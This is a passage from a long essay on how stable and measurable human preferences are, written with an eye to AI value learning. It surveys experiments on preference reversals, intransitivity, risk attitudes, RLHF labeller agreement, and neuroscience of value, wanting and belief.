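People who don't become attached to their belongings might be more likely to take up dealing. List tested for this and found that experience itself played a significant part.

It is less clear whether these people discovered their preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden proposed an alternative called shaping, in which people in a market see what others pay and adjust their own valuations to match. Either process would make bids more orderly, but under shaping, a different starting price would have led the same people to settle on different values. The anchoring experiments suggest that this can happen, and Ariely and colleagues report that market forces do not necessarily reduce the effect of an anchor. The baseball dealers may have learned to think of memorabilia as stock, rather than learning how much they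 liked it.

Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis applies best to choices that people make often and learn about quickly. Someone who regularly buys wine will find out which bottles she likes. Few people can choose a career or decide whether to have children several times and compare the results, so they have little chance to discover these preferences in the way he describes.

### Changing one's mind without going in circles

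Preferences that go in a circle would be stronger evidence against a stable structure than a price that moves up and down. If Anna prefers cake to salad, salad to soup and soup to cake, no scores given to the three foods can match her preferences. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported producing such circles with five gambles. The prize fell in small steps from $5 to $4 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Some people ignored the slight difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and chose the larger prize each time. But when they compared the first and last gambles, they noticed the difference in odds and chose the smaller prize.

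In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that this and more than 20 other studies had mostly failed to show that anyone's preferences were circular. Researchers usually ask each question many times and look at which option the person chooses most often. Those most frequent choices may form a circle even though the person never had a circular preference.

Suppose Anna's ranking changes with her mood. On a third of days it is cake, salad, soup. On another third it is salad, soup, cake, and on the rest it is soup, cake, salad. Over many days, she chooses cake over salad two-thirds of the time, salad over soup two-thirds of the time, and soup over cake two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

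This explanation can be tested, because it does not fit every possible set of choices. Any consistent ranking can include at most two of the three preferences "cake over salad", "salad over soup" and "soup over cake". Whatever mixture of rankings Anna has, the three proportions must therefore satisfy

*P*(cake over salad) + *P*(salad over soup) + *P*(soup over cake) ≤ 2

In the example, the three probabilities add up to exactly 2. If each were 80%, they would add up to 2.4, and at least some of her preferences would have to be circular. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most of the existing data passed tests of this kind, as did nearly everyone in their updated version of Tversky's experiment. Michael Birnbaum has objected that their analysis treats a person's repeated answers as independent, which they may not be.

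This supports the idea that people have preferences at any given moment, but it complicates extracting a single ranking from Anna, because on this account she has at least three. An AI could find all of them and learn how often each occurs, but it would still have to decide whether to follow the one she has today, the one she has most often, or some combination.

### Risk-taking over six months

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or two. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested whether risk preferences are stable for longer. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of willingness to take risks. Some were questionnaires about general attitude to risk, others asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and the rest were behavioural tasks, including choices between lotteries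 for real money. After six months, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

In the questionnaires, people who described themselves as willing to take risks in one area of life generally said the same about other areas, and they reported more risky behaviour. Frey and colleagues could summarise much of this with a single score for each person, comparable to a general intelligence score, and it remained stable over the six months. Results on the behavioural tasks were much less stable and had little relation to the questionnaires or even to each other.

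This result is awkward for economists, who have traditionally trusted choices with real consequences more than what people say about themselves. One possible explanation is that the tasks measure attitudes to risk poorly, since the results also depend on arithmetic, attention and the peculiarities of each task's format. Another is that the questionnaires measure a stable opinion that people have about themselves. The connection with risky habits counts against this second explanation, but not decisively, because people reported their own habits too.

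### Telling an AI what you want

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared words with choices as ways of communicating a preference to an AI. They asked 267 American adults to choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these from a person's earlier choices, and another tried to predict them from the written instructions alone. The predictions could affect what the person was paid.

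The copy given all 13 of a person's choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were as useful as the instructions. But a copy given no information about the person was right 65% of the time, only nine percentage points less than the copy given all 13 choices, so much of the accuracy came from what people have in common.

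Accuracy also depended on how hard the question was. The copy that had access to the choices predicted 99% of the answers when one lottery was plainly better, and 69% when the options were close in value.

The instructions may have failed because people could not put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's earlier choices, accuracy rose to 73%, though its instructions were also more than six times as long as the human ones. Most people did not know which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate copy, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

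The advantage of choices was largest for people whose decisions departed from expected utility in ways associated with the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose you would rather have $30 for certain than an 80% chance of $40. You should then also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because the new chances are just a quarter of the old ones:

*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40) implies 0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(40)

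Many people take the certain $30 but switch to the $40 in the second case. Ellis and Huang gave each person four chances to be inconsistent in this way, in either direction, and three-quarters of people were inconsistent at least once. Among those who were always consistent, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional inconsistency reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 points for the choices.

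Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still guide their choices. Some may simply be less consistent. Someone who tossed a coin for every decision would show two of the four inconsistencies on average and be hard to predict by any method. But random choice does not readily explain why the instructions were worse affected, so complexity is probably part of the explanation.

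The experiment also measured success by whether the AI predicted later choices. This seems fair for lotteries, but it would give the wrong answer for a dieter who writes "bring me salad" and then chooses cake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose, for example because they are impatient.

### The judgements that train chatbots

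Companies that train chatbots on human ratings collect preferences on a much larger scale, usually by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better. Two people who judged at random would agree half the time. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the labellers for an early model of this sort agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their researchers agreed with their paid workers about 63% of the time.

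These figures do not measure how stable any one labeller's preferences are. If two labellers had the same preferences and each made an independent mistake 16% of the time, they would agree on about 73% of the pairs, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. They would also agree on 73% if they never made mistakes but had different preferences on the other 27%. To tell which is the case, a company would have to give the same labeller the same pair again, after they had forgotten their first answer.

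As in the gambling experiments, people's preferences between responses can change with the format of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the scores people gave to individual responses with the choices they made between two. The scores and choices disagreed about 60% of the time, though not all of these were outright reversals, because scores often tie. Labellers also seemed to give higher scores to responses packed with information, but to favour accuracy when they compared two responses side by side.

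Style can also sway labellers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people notice fewer factual errors in a response that sounds assertive. Collecting more labels would not correct this bias, because most labellers share it.

### Which preferences stay put

Preferences look most stable when one option is clearly better by the person's own standards. People seldom choose a plainly worse lottery, and they rank a good wine above an ordinary one even when an arbitrary number has changed how much they would pay for both. An AI could guess these preferences without studying the person.

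Broad attitudes, such as a general willingness to take risks, seem to last for at least six months when people describe them in questionnaires. An AI could use them to predict what sort of life someone will lead, but they would help little in predicting which of two similar lotteries that person will pick on a particular day. A few recent choices are a better guide to the next one.

Exact trade-offs are the least stable part of people's preferences. How much money a bet is worth to someone, or how much accuracy a reader would give up for detail, can change within an hour when the question is asked in a different form. Repeated trading can make these valuations consistent, but it is unclear from the experiments whether it reveals values people already had or gives them new ones. A utility function depends on these trade-offs as well as on the order of a person's preferences. Fred would almost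 certainly say on any day, however we asked, that he prefers the diamond to an empty box, but his 60% for the ruby might well have been 50% or 75% if we had asked him for a price first.

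## Brain recordings: looking for value, desire and belief

Fred's valuation of the ruby may vary because the questions distort his answers. If his brain holds a steadier value, an AI could read it without asking him anything. Neuroscientists have looked for such a value since the 1990s, often in monkeys, because they can place fine electrodes in a monkey's brain and record single neurons while it chooses.

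### Neurons that track what a juice is worth

The best candidate comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, for example, a drop of grape was worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple.

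*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the types of neuron found in the experiment. Offer value cells each tracked the value of one of the juices on offer. Chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey picked, so in our example they would respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple. Other cells registered only which juice it picked. The value responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

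In later experiments, neurons in the region responded to how long the monkey had to wait and how hard it had to work, as well as to the type and amount of juice. In one study, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons tracked the combined value of juice and picture. According to *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* (2023), monkeys' choices could be predicted with 80% accuracy from as few as ten neurons. When a monkey had drunk its fill of one reward, it gave up less of the other to get more of the first, and the neurons' responses changed to match.

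The responses of some neurons even satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom that some mixture of the best and worst of three gambles is exactly as good as the middle one. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found such mixtures from the choices of two monkeys. They also recorded neurons in the amygdala, a deeper region involved in emotion, and found some that responded equally to the mixture and the middle gamble when the monkey was indifferent between them. We found the utility of Fred's ruby in the same way, but from choices alone.

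Experiments on people mostly use brain scanners that measure blood oxygen, a rough guide to neural activity. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined 13 scanning studies and argued that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, represents food, money and other rewards on a single scale. They called this scale a common currency because it would let the brain compare things as different as a meal and a day off. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) defends the idea and describes the evidence as broad and convergent.

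In this research, "subjective value" refers to what someone chooses, not to how pleasant they consciously find it (*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*).

### Changing a choice with an electrode

A neuron could track value without affecting the animal's choices. To test whether value signals affect choice, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as they chose between juices. They reported in 2020 that a low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction, while a high current made choices more erratic.

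A referee commented in the paper's published *Peer Review File* that the ideal experiment would target only the neurons that encode the value of one option. Ballesta and colleagues could not do this because the current reached the neurons for both juices, so they relied on differences in how the two groups of neurons respond to extra activity. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa later found, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of two offers without altering the value of either.

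Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, more often than healthy people did. No single set of values can explain such choices, so the damage seems to have impaired their ability to compute or compare values.

Experiments on rodents are harder to reconcile. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reports that switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats had no effect on their economic choices. The same team had already found this for the outer part. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reports that inactivating a similar area disrupted choices in mice, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez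 and colleagues, 2023) reports that rats did need part of the region. The tasks differed, and a rodent's orbitofrontal cortex may not correspond closely to a monkey's.

In a press release from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa says that decisions about careers and marriage "probably utilize this circuit". That extrapolates a long way from the experiments, in which monkeys chose repeatedly between the same few drinks and tasted the result. Hardly anyone makes decisions about marriage often enough for an experimenter to measure an exchange rate between the options.

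### A natural unit for preference

Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the paper about the genie, concluded from this research that the brain encodes preferences cardinally, meaning that it records how much better one option is than another as well as which is better. He made this claim in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, posted as lukeprog (2011), and added that preferences have a natural unit, "action potentials per second". An action potential, or spike, is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends. Muehlhauser was mainly interested in combining different people's preferences, but his claim would also make it easier to extract one person's, because an AI could count spikes instead of asking Fred about lotteries.

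In the comments, Kaj Sotala doubted that the claim was true, since the brain is so complex that plausible accounts of it can be "dangerous oversimplifications". He asked Muehlhauser to submit it to a peer-reviewed journal. Scott Alexander worried that Muehlhauser was describing something closer to wanting, when CEV should start from something closer to approving. A smoker can crave a cigarette and disapprove of the craving, and on this view even a precise measurement of the craving would be the wrong input for CEV.

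Another commenter imagined modifying himself to multiply all his utilities by 100. He would make the same choices, because the ratios between his utilities would not change, but counting his spikes would suggest that he now cared a hundred times as much about everything.

Real neurons rescale themselves too, though less dramatically. The firing rate of an offer value cell depends on the range of values on offer in that session. If the values run from zero to *V*max, the rate for an offer of value *V* is roughly

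*r* = *r*min + (*r*max − *r*min) × *V* / *V*max

Suppose a neuron's firing rate runs from 5 to 25 spikes per second. If the best offer in a session is worth 4, an offer worth 2 produces 15 spikes per second. If the best offer is worth 10, the same offer produces only 9. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain that this adaptation is useful because a person may choose between ice creams one day and cars the next, and neurons that kept one scale for both would hardly distinguish between the ice creams.

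Ballesta's stimulation experiment shows why this matters for Muehlhauser's unit. The electrical current increased activity in the neurons for both juices, but the monkeys' choices shifted towards whichever juice was offered in the wider range of values. In our example, two extra spikes per second add 0.4 to the value of an offer when the best offer is worth 4, but 1 when the best is worth 10. So a spike doesn't stand for a fixed amount of value, even in the same neuron. Some neurons also fire less as value rises, so more spikes can mean a worse offer.

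An animal's preferences can stay stable while its neurons adapt. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) points out that if the rest of the brain didn't correct for the adaptation, a change of range would bias choices arbitrarily. In its experiments, a change of range did not affect monkeys' preferences, so it concludes that the decision circuit makes this correction. An AI reading the neurons would have to do the same, so it would need to know what range each neuron had adapted to.

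### How the other options change the signal

In some brain areas, a neuron's response to one option also depends on the other options available at the time. This is called divisive normalisation, and neuroscientists first described it in the visual system. A simple version is

*R*ᵢ = *R*max × *V*ᵢ / (σ + Σ *V*ⱼ)

where *V*ᵢ is the value of the option, Σ *V*ⱼ is the total value of all the options including that one, and σ is a constant. If *R*max is 100 and σ is 10, an option worth 20 produces about 67 spikes per second on its own, 40 beside another option worth 20, and 20 beside an option worth 70.

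Kenway Louie, Glimcher and colleagues found this pattern in a part of the monkey's parietal cortex that helps select eye movements. The formula preserves the order of the options but shrinks the differences between their firing rates as the total value grows. Two options worth 60 and 50 produce rates that differ by about 8.3 spikes per second. If a third option worth 40 is added, the difference falls to about 6.3, so random variation in firing should cause more mistakes in choosing between the original two. Louie and colleagues reported this effect in monkeys and people in 2013, but Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce it in people in 2020.

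Glimcher argues that the brain must also store values that do not depend on the alternatives. A person might learn to choose $1,000,000 over $100,000 and, separately, $1,000 over $100. If their brain recorded only how each sum compared with its alternative, $1,000 would have a high score and $100,000 a low one. They might then choose $1,000 over $100,000. People don't usually do this, so some part of the brain presumably stores value in more absolute terms.

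Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode a reward's value independently of the alternative. They report that neurons for apple juice responded to its value in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. But in an earlier experiment, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that a neuron responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could also get something better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute this to adaptation, which took 10 to 20 trials to complete. Others see it as evidence that the neurons encode a preference between two rewards and don't encode a value for either.

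What an AI could learn about value from neurons may depend on when it reads them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two offers one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two. An AI that read those neurons only at that point would learn how much better one offer was than the other, but not what either was worth.

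### Whether choosing requires a value

Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) is the most thorough challenge to the search for value. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers goods of every kind and does not depend on the alternatives. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), raises the possibility that the brain does not represent value at all. The published version suggests, more cautiously, that representing value in this sense and using it to choose is not the brain's default, though the brain may work values out when it needs to.

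Hayden and Niv observe that people can often choose without assigning values to their options. If you are very thirsty, you will take an orange over a car, and if you need to get somewhere, you will take the car. Neither choice requires working out what the orange or the car is worth. Someone looking for a flat could pick the cheapest, or the one that is best on the most features, without giving each flat a total score. In laboratory studies, people prefer to compare options one feature at a time. A rule that compares gambles on one feature, and moves to the next only if the first does not decide the choice, can even reproduce the Allais pattern that Ellis and Huang found in three-quarters of their participants.

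People also make trade-offs, such as paying more rent for a shorter commute, and monkeys in the juice experiments clearly do. Defenders of value can cite this in reply, but the brain could make trade-offs by comparing options one feature at a time. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) showed monkeys options whose features appeared as separate pictures, and tracked their eyes. Orbitofrontal neurons encoded the value of the feature the monkey was looking at, regardless of the option's other features. If this is how the region usually works, an AI could find out how much a monkey likes a large drink and how much it dislikes waiting, but would not find the option's total value there.

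Hayden and Niv also argue that because experimenters infer value from choices, anything that influences choices will correlate with value. For example, a valuable offer also attracts attention and makes an animal move faster. Tom Schonberg and colleagues have shown that drawing people's attention to an item can change their preferences, although the item is no better than before. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes too. Hayden and Niv say that such a change in preference should affect neurons that encode preference but not neurons that encode value. But if value and preference always change together, experimenters can't tell which kind of neuron they have found, and if the two can differ, it is unclear how to define value. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

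The stimulation experiments partly address the worry about attention and movement, because neither readily explains why a current would bias choices towards the juice with the wider range. The worry about preference remains, because CEV needs more than the number that best explains an animal's choices, as the dieter who gives in to temptation shows. Someone who thinks a value is just that number would not share this worry.

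A signal can also resemble a value without being one. Honeybees choose a new nest by sending out scouts. About 20 features of a site matter, but a scout typically checks only three or four, and not very accurately. If she likes the site, she advertises it to the swarm, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. Her signal correlates with the site's quality, even though no bee has calculated the site's value. Hayden and Niv suggest that some of the brain's apparent value signals may be similar.

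Other signals may represent which option is on offer rather than how much it is worth. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis trained a computer to recognise from neural activity which of four amounts of juice a picture promised, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml. The computer succeeded, but it may only have learned to tell four outcomes apart, just as one can tell four faces apart without ranking them. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml presented together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the monkey has never seen that combination. They knew of no one who had tried this.

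*Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) describes brain scans of 14 people choosing between a sum of money and either a single item or a bundle. A bundle is a harder case than two drops of juice, because people may value a second item less once they have the first. As for the amygdala result, if a neuron responds equally to two different gambles exactly when the monkey is indifferent between them, it is probably not just identifying the gambles.

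### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns directly which actions to take. In one model of how this could work, the actor-critic model, the critic predicts how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. The actor selects an action and becomes more likely to repeat it if the result is better than the critic predicted.

Suppose an animal can press four levers, which deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it learns as an actor-critic does, it may end up always pressing the third, with action weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the actor. No other strategy earns more juice, but the weights do not show that the fourth lever is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. An AI with a perfect readout of the actor would learn what the animal does but almost nothing about how it ranks the alternatives.

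A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues gives some support to this idea. People learned to choose between two options that sometimes won money, and separately between two that sometimes lost it. When later offered the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing one. Hayden and Niv think the participants had learned a habit of choosing that option over the one it was paired with, and had never learned what it was worth. Palminteri and colleagues instead proposed that people do learn values, but measure them against the average for the situation. On either explanation, whatever number the brain stores is a poor guide to which option a person would rather have.

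If Hayden and Niv are right about most choices, a brain readout would give the AI a policy. The AI would still have to decide which desires and which errors to attribute to the person, as in the example of Anna and her cake.

*Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, describes the question of whether choices always require an integrated value as still unresolved. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) accepts the standard account of value neurons, but says that researchers are still investigating how functions are divided between the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas.

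Engineers may be able to use brain recordings before this question is answered, because a device that helps someone pick a drink needs only a signal that predicts which one they will pick. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) explores brain-machine interfaces that would read how much an outcome matters to the user, much as existing ones read an intended movement.

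### Wanting without liking

Scott Alexander's question about wanting and approving assumes that desire has parts that can occur separately. The best evidence that they can comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists who since the 1980s have studied the difference between wanting something and liking it. They measure liking in rats by the animals' facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

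In experiments reported in 1998, Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Many people thought dopamine, a chemical messenger, was the brain's source of pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They seemed to have lost the desire for food without losing the enjoyment of it.

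Wanting can also increase without liking. Mice with a mutation that gave them extra dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward, but did not seem to like the taste any more than other mice did. Berridge and Robinson think something similar happens in addiction. Repeated drug use, they propose, sensitises the system for wanting, so an addict may crave the drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

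In 2013, Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, reported an even stranger case. They taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, although they had not tasted salt since getting the drugs and had only bad memories of the lever.

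An AI that had read those rats' brains the day before would have found a strong aversion to the lever. The craving came from their memories combined with the new state of their bodies. To predict it, the AI would have needed to know how the brain produces wants, as well as which wants it had produced so far.

The value signals in monkeys are closer to wanting than to liking, because experimenters define them by what the monkeys choose. Hayden and Niv say in a footnote that their definition has the same limitation. Muehlhauser had noted the distinction between wanting and liking in *The Neuroscience of Desire*, warning that someone who pursued only pleasure might not be fully satisfied.

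Wanting or liking something is different from approving of it. A 2009 experiment by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel comes closer to Alexander's concern. They scanned dieters who rated foods for taste and healthiness and then chose what to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both health and taste in dieters who resisted unhealthy food, but only taste in those who gave in.

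All of these people were trying to eat well, but the signal reflected their views about health only if they acted on them. An AI that used this signal to measure what the weaker-willed dieters valued would conclude that they did not care about their health. It might find their disapproval of cake elsewhere in the brain, but it would need a way to recognise it.

### Three ways to press a lever

Actions can also conflict because different systems produce them. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan distinguishes three. The planning (model-based) system predicts what each action will lead to and evaluates the outcomes. The habit (model-free) system relies on how well each action has turned out in the past, without predicting what it will lead to. The Pavlovian system produces built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from danger.

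Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese worth 10 points to it, and then discovers that the cheese is poisoned, which makes it worth −50. The planning system can work out at once that pressing the lever is a bad idea. The habit system still has a value of 10 for the lever, and changes it only when the rat presses the lever and experiences the result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

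The term in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than expected. Schultz and colleagues found that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys roughly tracks this error. The neurons respond to an unexpected drop of water, but stop responding to the water once a tone reliably precedes it. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the first piece of poisoned cheese reduces the lever's value from 10 to 4, and the second reduces it to −1.4, so a rat acting from habit would eat poison twice before it began to avoid the lever.

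In 1982, Christopher Adams found such a conflict in real rats. He trained them to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with illness so that the rats came to dislike them. In a later test, rats with moderate practice pressed the lever less, but rats with much more practice kept pressing. The effect of long practice has been hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times and reported in 2018 that every attempt had failed.

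Pavlovian responses can be even harder to change. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a bowl of food moved away from chicks twice as fast as they approached it, and came closer only when they ran away from it. The chicks kept running towards it.

The rat's planning and habit systems both aim at food that is good for it, but the habit system is out of date, so these conflicts do not show that an animal has several sets of desires. An AI that found values of −50 and 10 for the same lever could treat the 10 as a mistaken belief about cheese and correct it, as it corrected Fred's belief about the diamond. To do so, it would have to know that the 10 came from a habit, which it could not tell from the number alone.

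### The hidden utility function

Muehlhauser hoped that this division would help CEV. In a later post, he suggested that if habits and reflexes cause people's inconsistencies, the planning system might contain a "hidden" utility function that would be visible without their interference. His first reaction was that he might accept the planning system's goals as his own values and dismiss the rest as crude approximations that evolution had found useful. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the planning system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

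Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it was so convenient. He imagined someone jumping up to announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" A commenter argued that evolution had only ever acted on the combined output of the three systems, so there was no reason to expect any one of them to be sensible by itself.

The planner also needs a source for its utilities. A rat can work out by planning that the lever leads to poisoned cheese, but not that being ill is bad. Dayan describes the planner's utilities as sensitive to motivation, so they change with hunger and thirst. In the salt experiment, a bodily need instantly transformed the rats' response to a lever. Removing everything except the planner might leave a system that could plan very well but had no desires to plan for.

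Many of the inconsistencies in people's choices also seem to come from deliberation. The students who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot were not acting out of habit, and some of them defended both answers after hearing about the money pump. A planner that works out its preferences anew for each question could produce such reversals without habits.

The brain may not have separate systems for planning and habit. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues scanned people playing a game designed to distinguish the two, and found that signals in the ventral striatum reflected both. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people given better instructions for the same game behaved almost entirely like planners. Some of what looked like habit may have been sensible planning by people who had misunderstood the rules.

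In *The Neuroscience of Desire*, Muehlhauser described a second dispute, over whether the brain's valuation systems all contribute to one final value or produce separate values that can still conflict at the point of action. He considered the dispute unresolved but leaned towards a single final value. A single value would explain how an animal manages to act, but it would include the habits and reflexes that he hoped to leave out.

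### A single signal for every thought

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, has proposed a version of the single-value view. In a series of posts begun in 2023, he suggests that the brain gives every thought a score, which he calls its valence. If the thought of getting up to make tea has a positive valence, you keep it in mind and start to act on it. If the valence is negative, you drop the thought and another takes its place. In his account, planning is a series of thoughts scored by this same system and needs no separate set of values.

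Byrnes distinguishes valence from pleasure, since people often do things they don't enjoy. He can also explain why people want things they disapprove of. For a reluctant smoker, the thought of a cigarette has positive valence, but the thought of being someone who smokes has negative valence. The same signal evaluates both thoughts, and what the smoker does depends on which one he has in mind.

This would simplify an AI's search, because it could look for one signal instead of deciding which of several systems to trust. However, the signal would score thoughts rather than outcomes, as a utility function does. "Taking the safe bet" and "giving up a chance of $16" could describe the same action but have very different valences. Byrnes's theory therefore fits the evidence that people's answers depend on the question, but the AI would find no single number for the bet and would have to decide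 which way of thinking about it should count.

The theory is also largely untested. Byrnes bases it on what neuroscientists already know about dopamine and learning, and recordings from monkeys choosing juice are only indirect evidence about how people respond to a thought.

### Where a belief would be

Neuroscientists have studied belief much less than value. In 2008, Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen scanned 14 adults as they judged statements true, false or impossible to decide. The statements covered subjects as different as mathematics, geography and ethics. The clearest difference between belief and disbelief was that belief produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

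This is the area where Levy and Glimcher located the common currency of value. Perhaps people find it mildly rewarding to accept a statement, or perhaps the area does something more general that both believing and valuing require. If an AI saw activity there while Fred looked at box A, it could not tell from the location alone whether he wanted what was in the box or had just accepted that the diamond was there.

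Russell Poldrack calls this kind of guess, from an active brain area back to a mental process, reverse inference. In 2006, he used a database of scanning studies to work out how reliable it is for language and Broca's area, one of the best-known pairings of a mental ability with a part of the brain. Activity in Broca's area turned out to be 2.3 times as likely in studies of language as in other studies. Someone who started with even odds that a task involved language should therefore raise their estimate to

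2.3 / (2.3 + 1) ≈ 70%

This is weak evidence, because the area is also active in many tasks that don't involve language.

Poldrack and Tal Yarkoni argued in a 2016 review that the problem is widespread. Psychologists divide the mind into categories such as attention, memory and emotion, many of which are far older than brain scanning. Researchers who combine thousands of studies find that most of these categories involve many brain areas, and that most areas respond to tasks from several categories. Poldrack and Yarkoni suggest using large datasets to work out which categories fit the brain and which need revising. They expect to improve psychology's vocabulary rather than discard it, which is a much less drastic position than Churchland's.

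Two mental states can be different even if they appear in the same place on a brain scan. Each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a scanner would blur together neurons for belief and desire if they sat side by side, as neurons for apple and grape juice do. The complete readout that Yudkowsky imagined would not have this problem. But researchers found the apple juice neurons by comparing their activity with an exchange rate they had already worked out from the monkey's choices. To find the neurons for a belief in the same way, they would first need to know what the person believed.

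### Reading the words in someone's head

Brain decoding tries to translate thoughts directly into language, which might seem to avoid the problem. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2023. They scanned three people's brains while each listened to 16 hours of stories, then modelled how each person's brain responds to the meaning of words. To decode a new story, they used a language model to generate possible continuations and kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan.

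The decoder's output captured the gist of a story more often than its wording. When a participant heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It also worked to some extent when people silently imagined telling a story or watched a film without sound. A decoder trained on one person did little better than chance on another, and people could defeat it by doing something else in their heads, such as naming animals.

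Newer decoders need less from their users. Tang and Huth showed in 2025 that they could adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning, even if that person only watched silent films. That year, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, using electrodes in the motor cortex.

These systems recover content, but not a person's attitude to it. The participant who heard about the driver's licence was following someone else's story. She did not believe that she herself couldn't drive. The decoder would presumably have produced similar words if she had doubted the speaker or envied her. If it produced "the diamond is in box A" from Fred's brain, Fred might believe this, hope it is true, or be remembering what a salesman had told him.

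An AI could scan people as they thought about statements they accepted and statements they rejected, as Harris and colleagues did, and try to learn the difference. But it would have to rely on what those people said they accepted. Juliet sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but behaves as if they weren't. Her scan would probably match those of other people who sincerely say the same, and the AI would record that she believes it.

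## Fully readable systems: a microprocessor and language models

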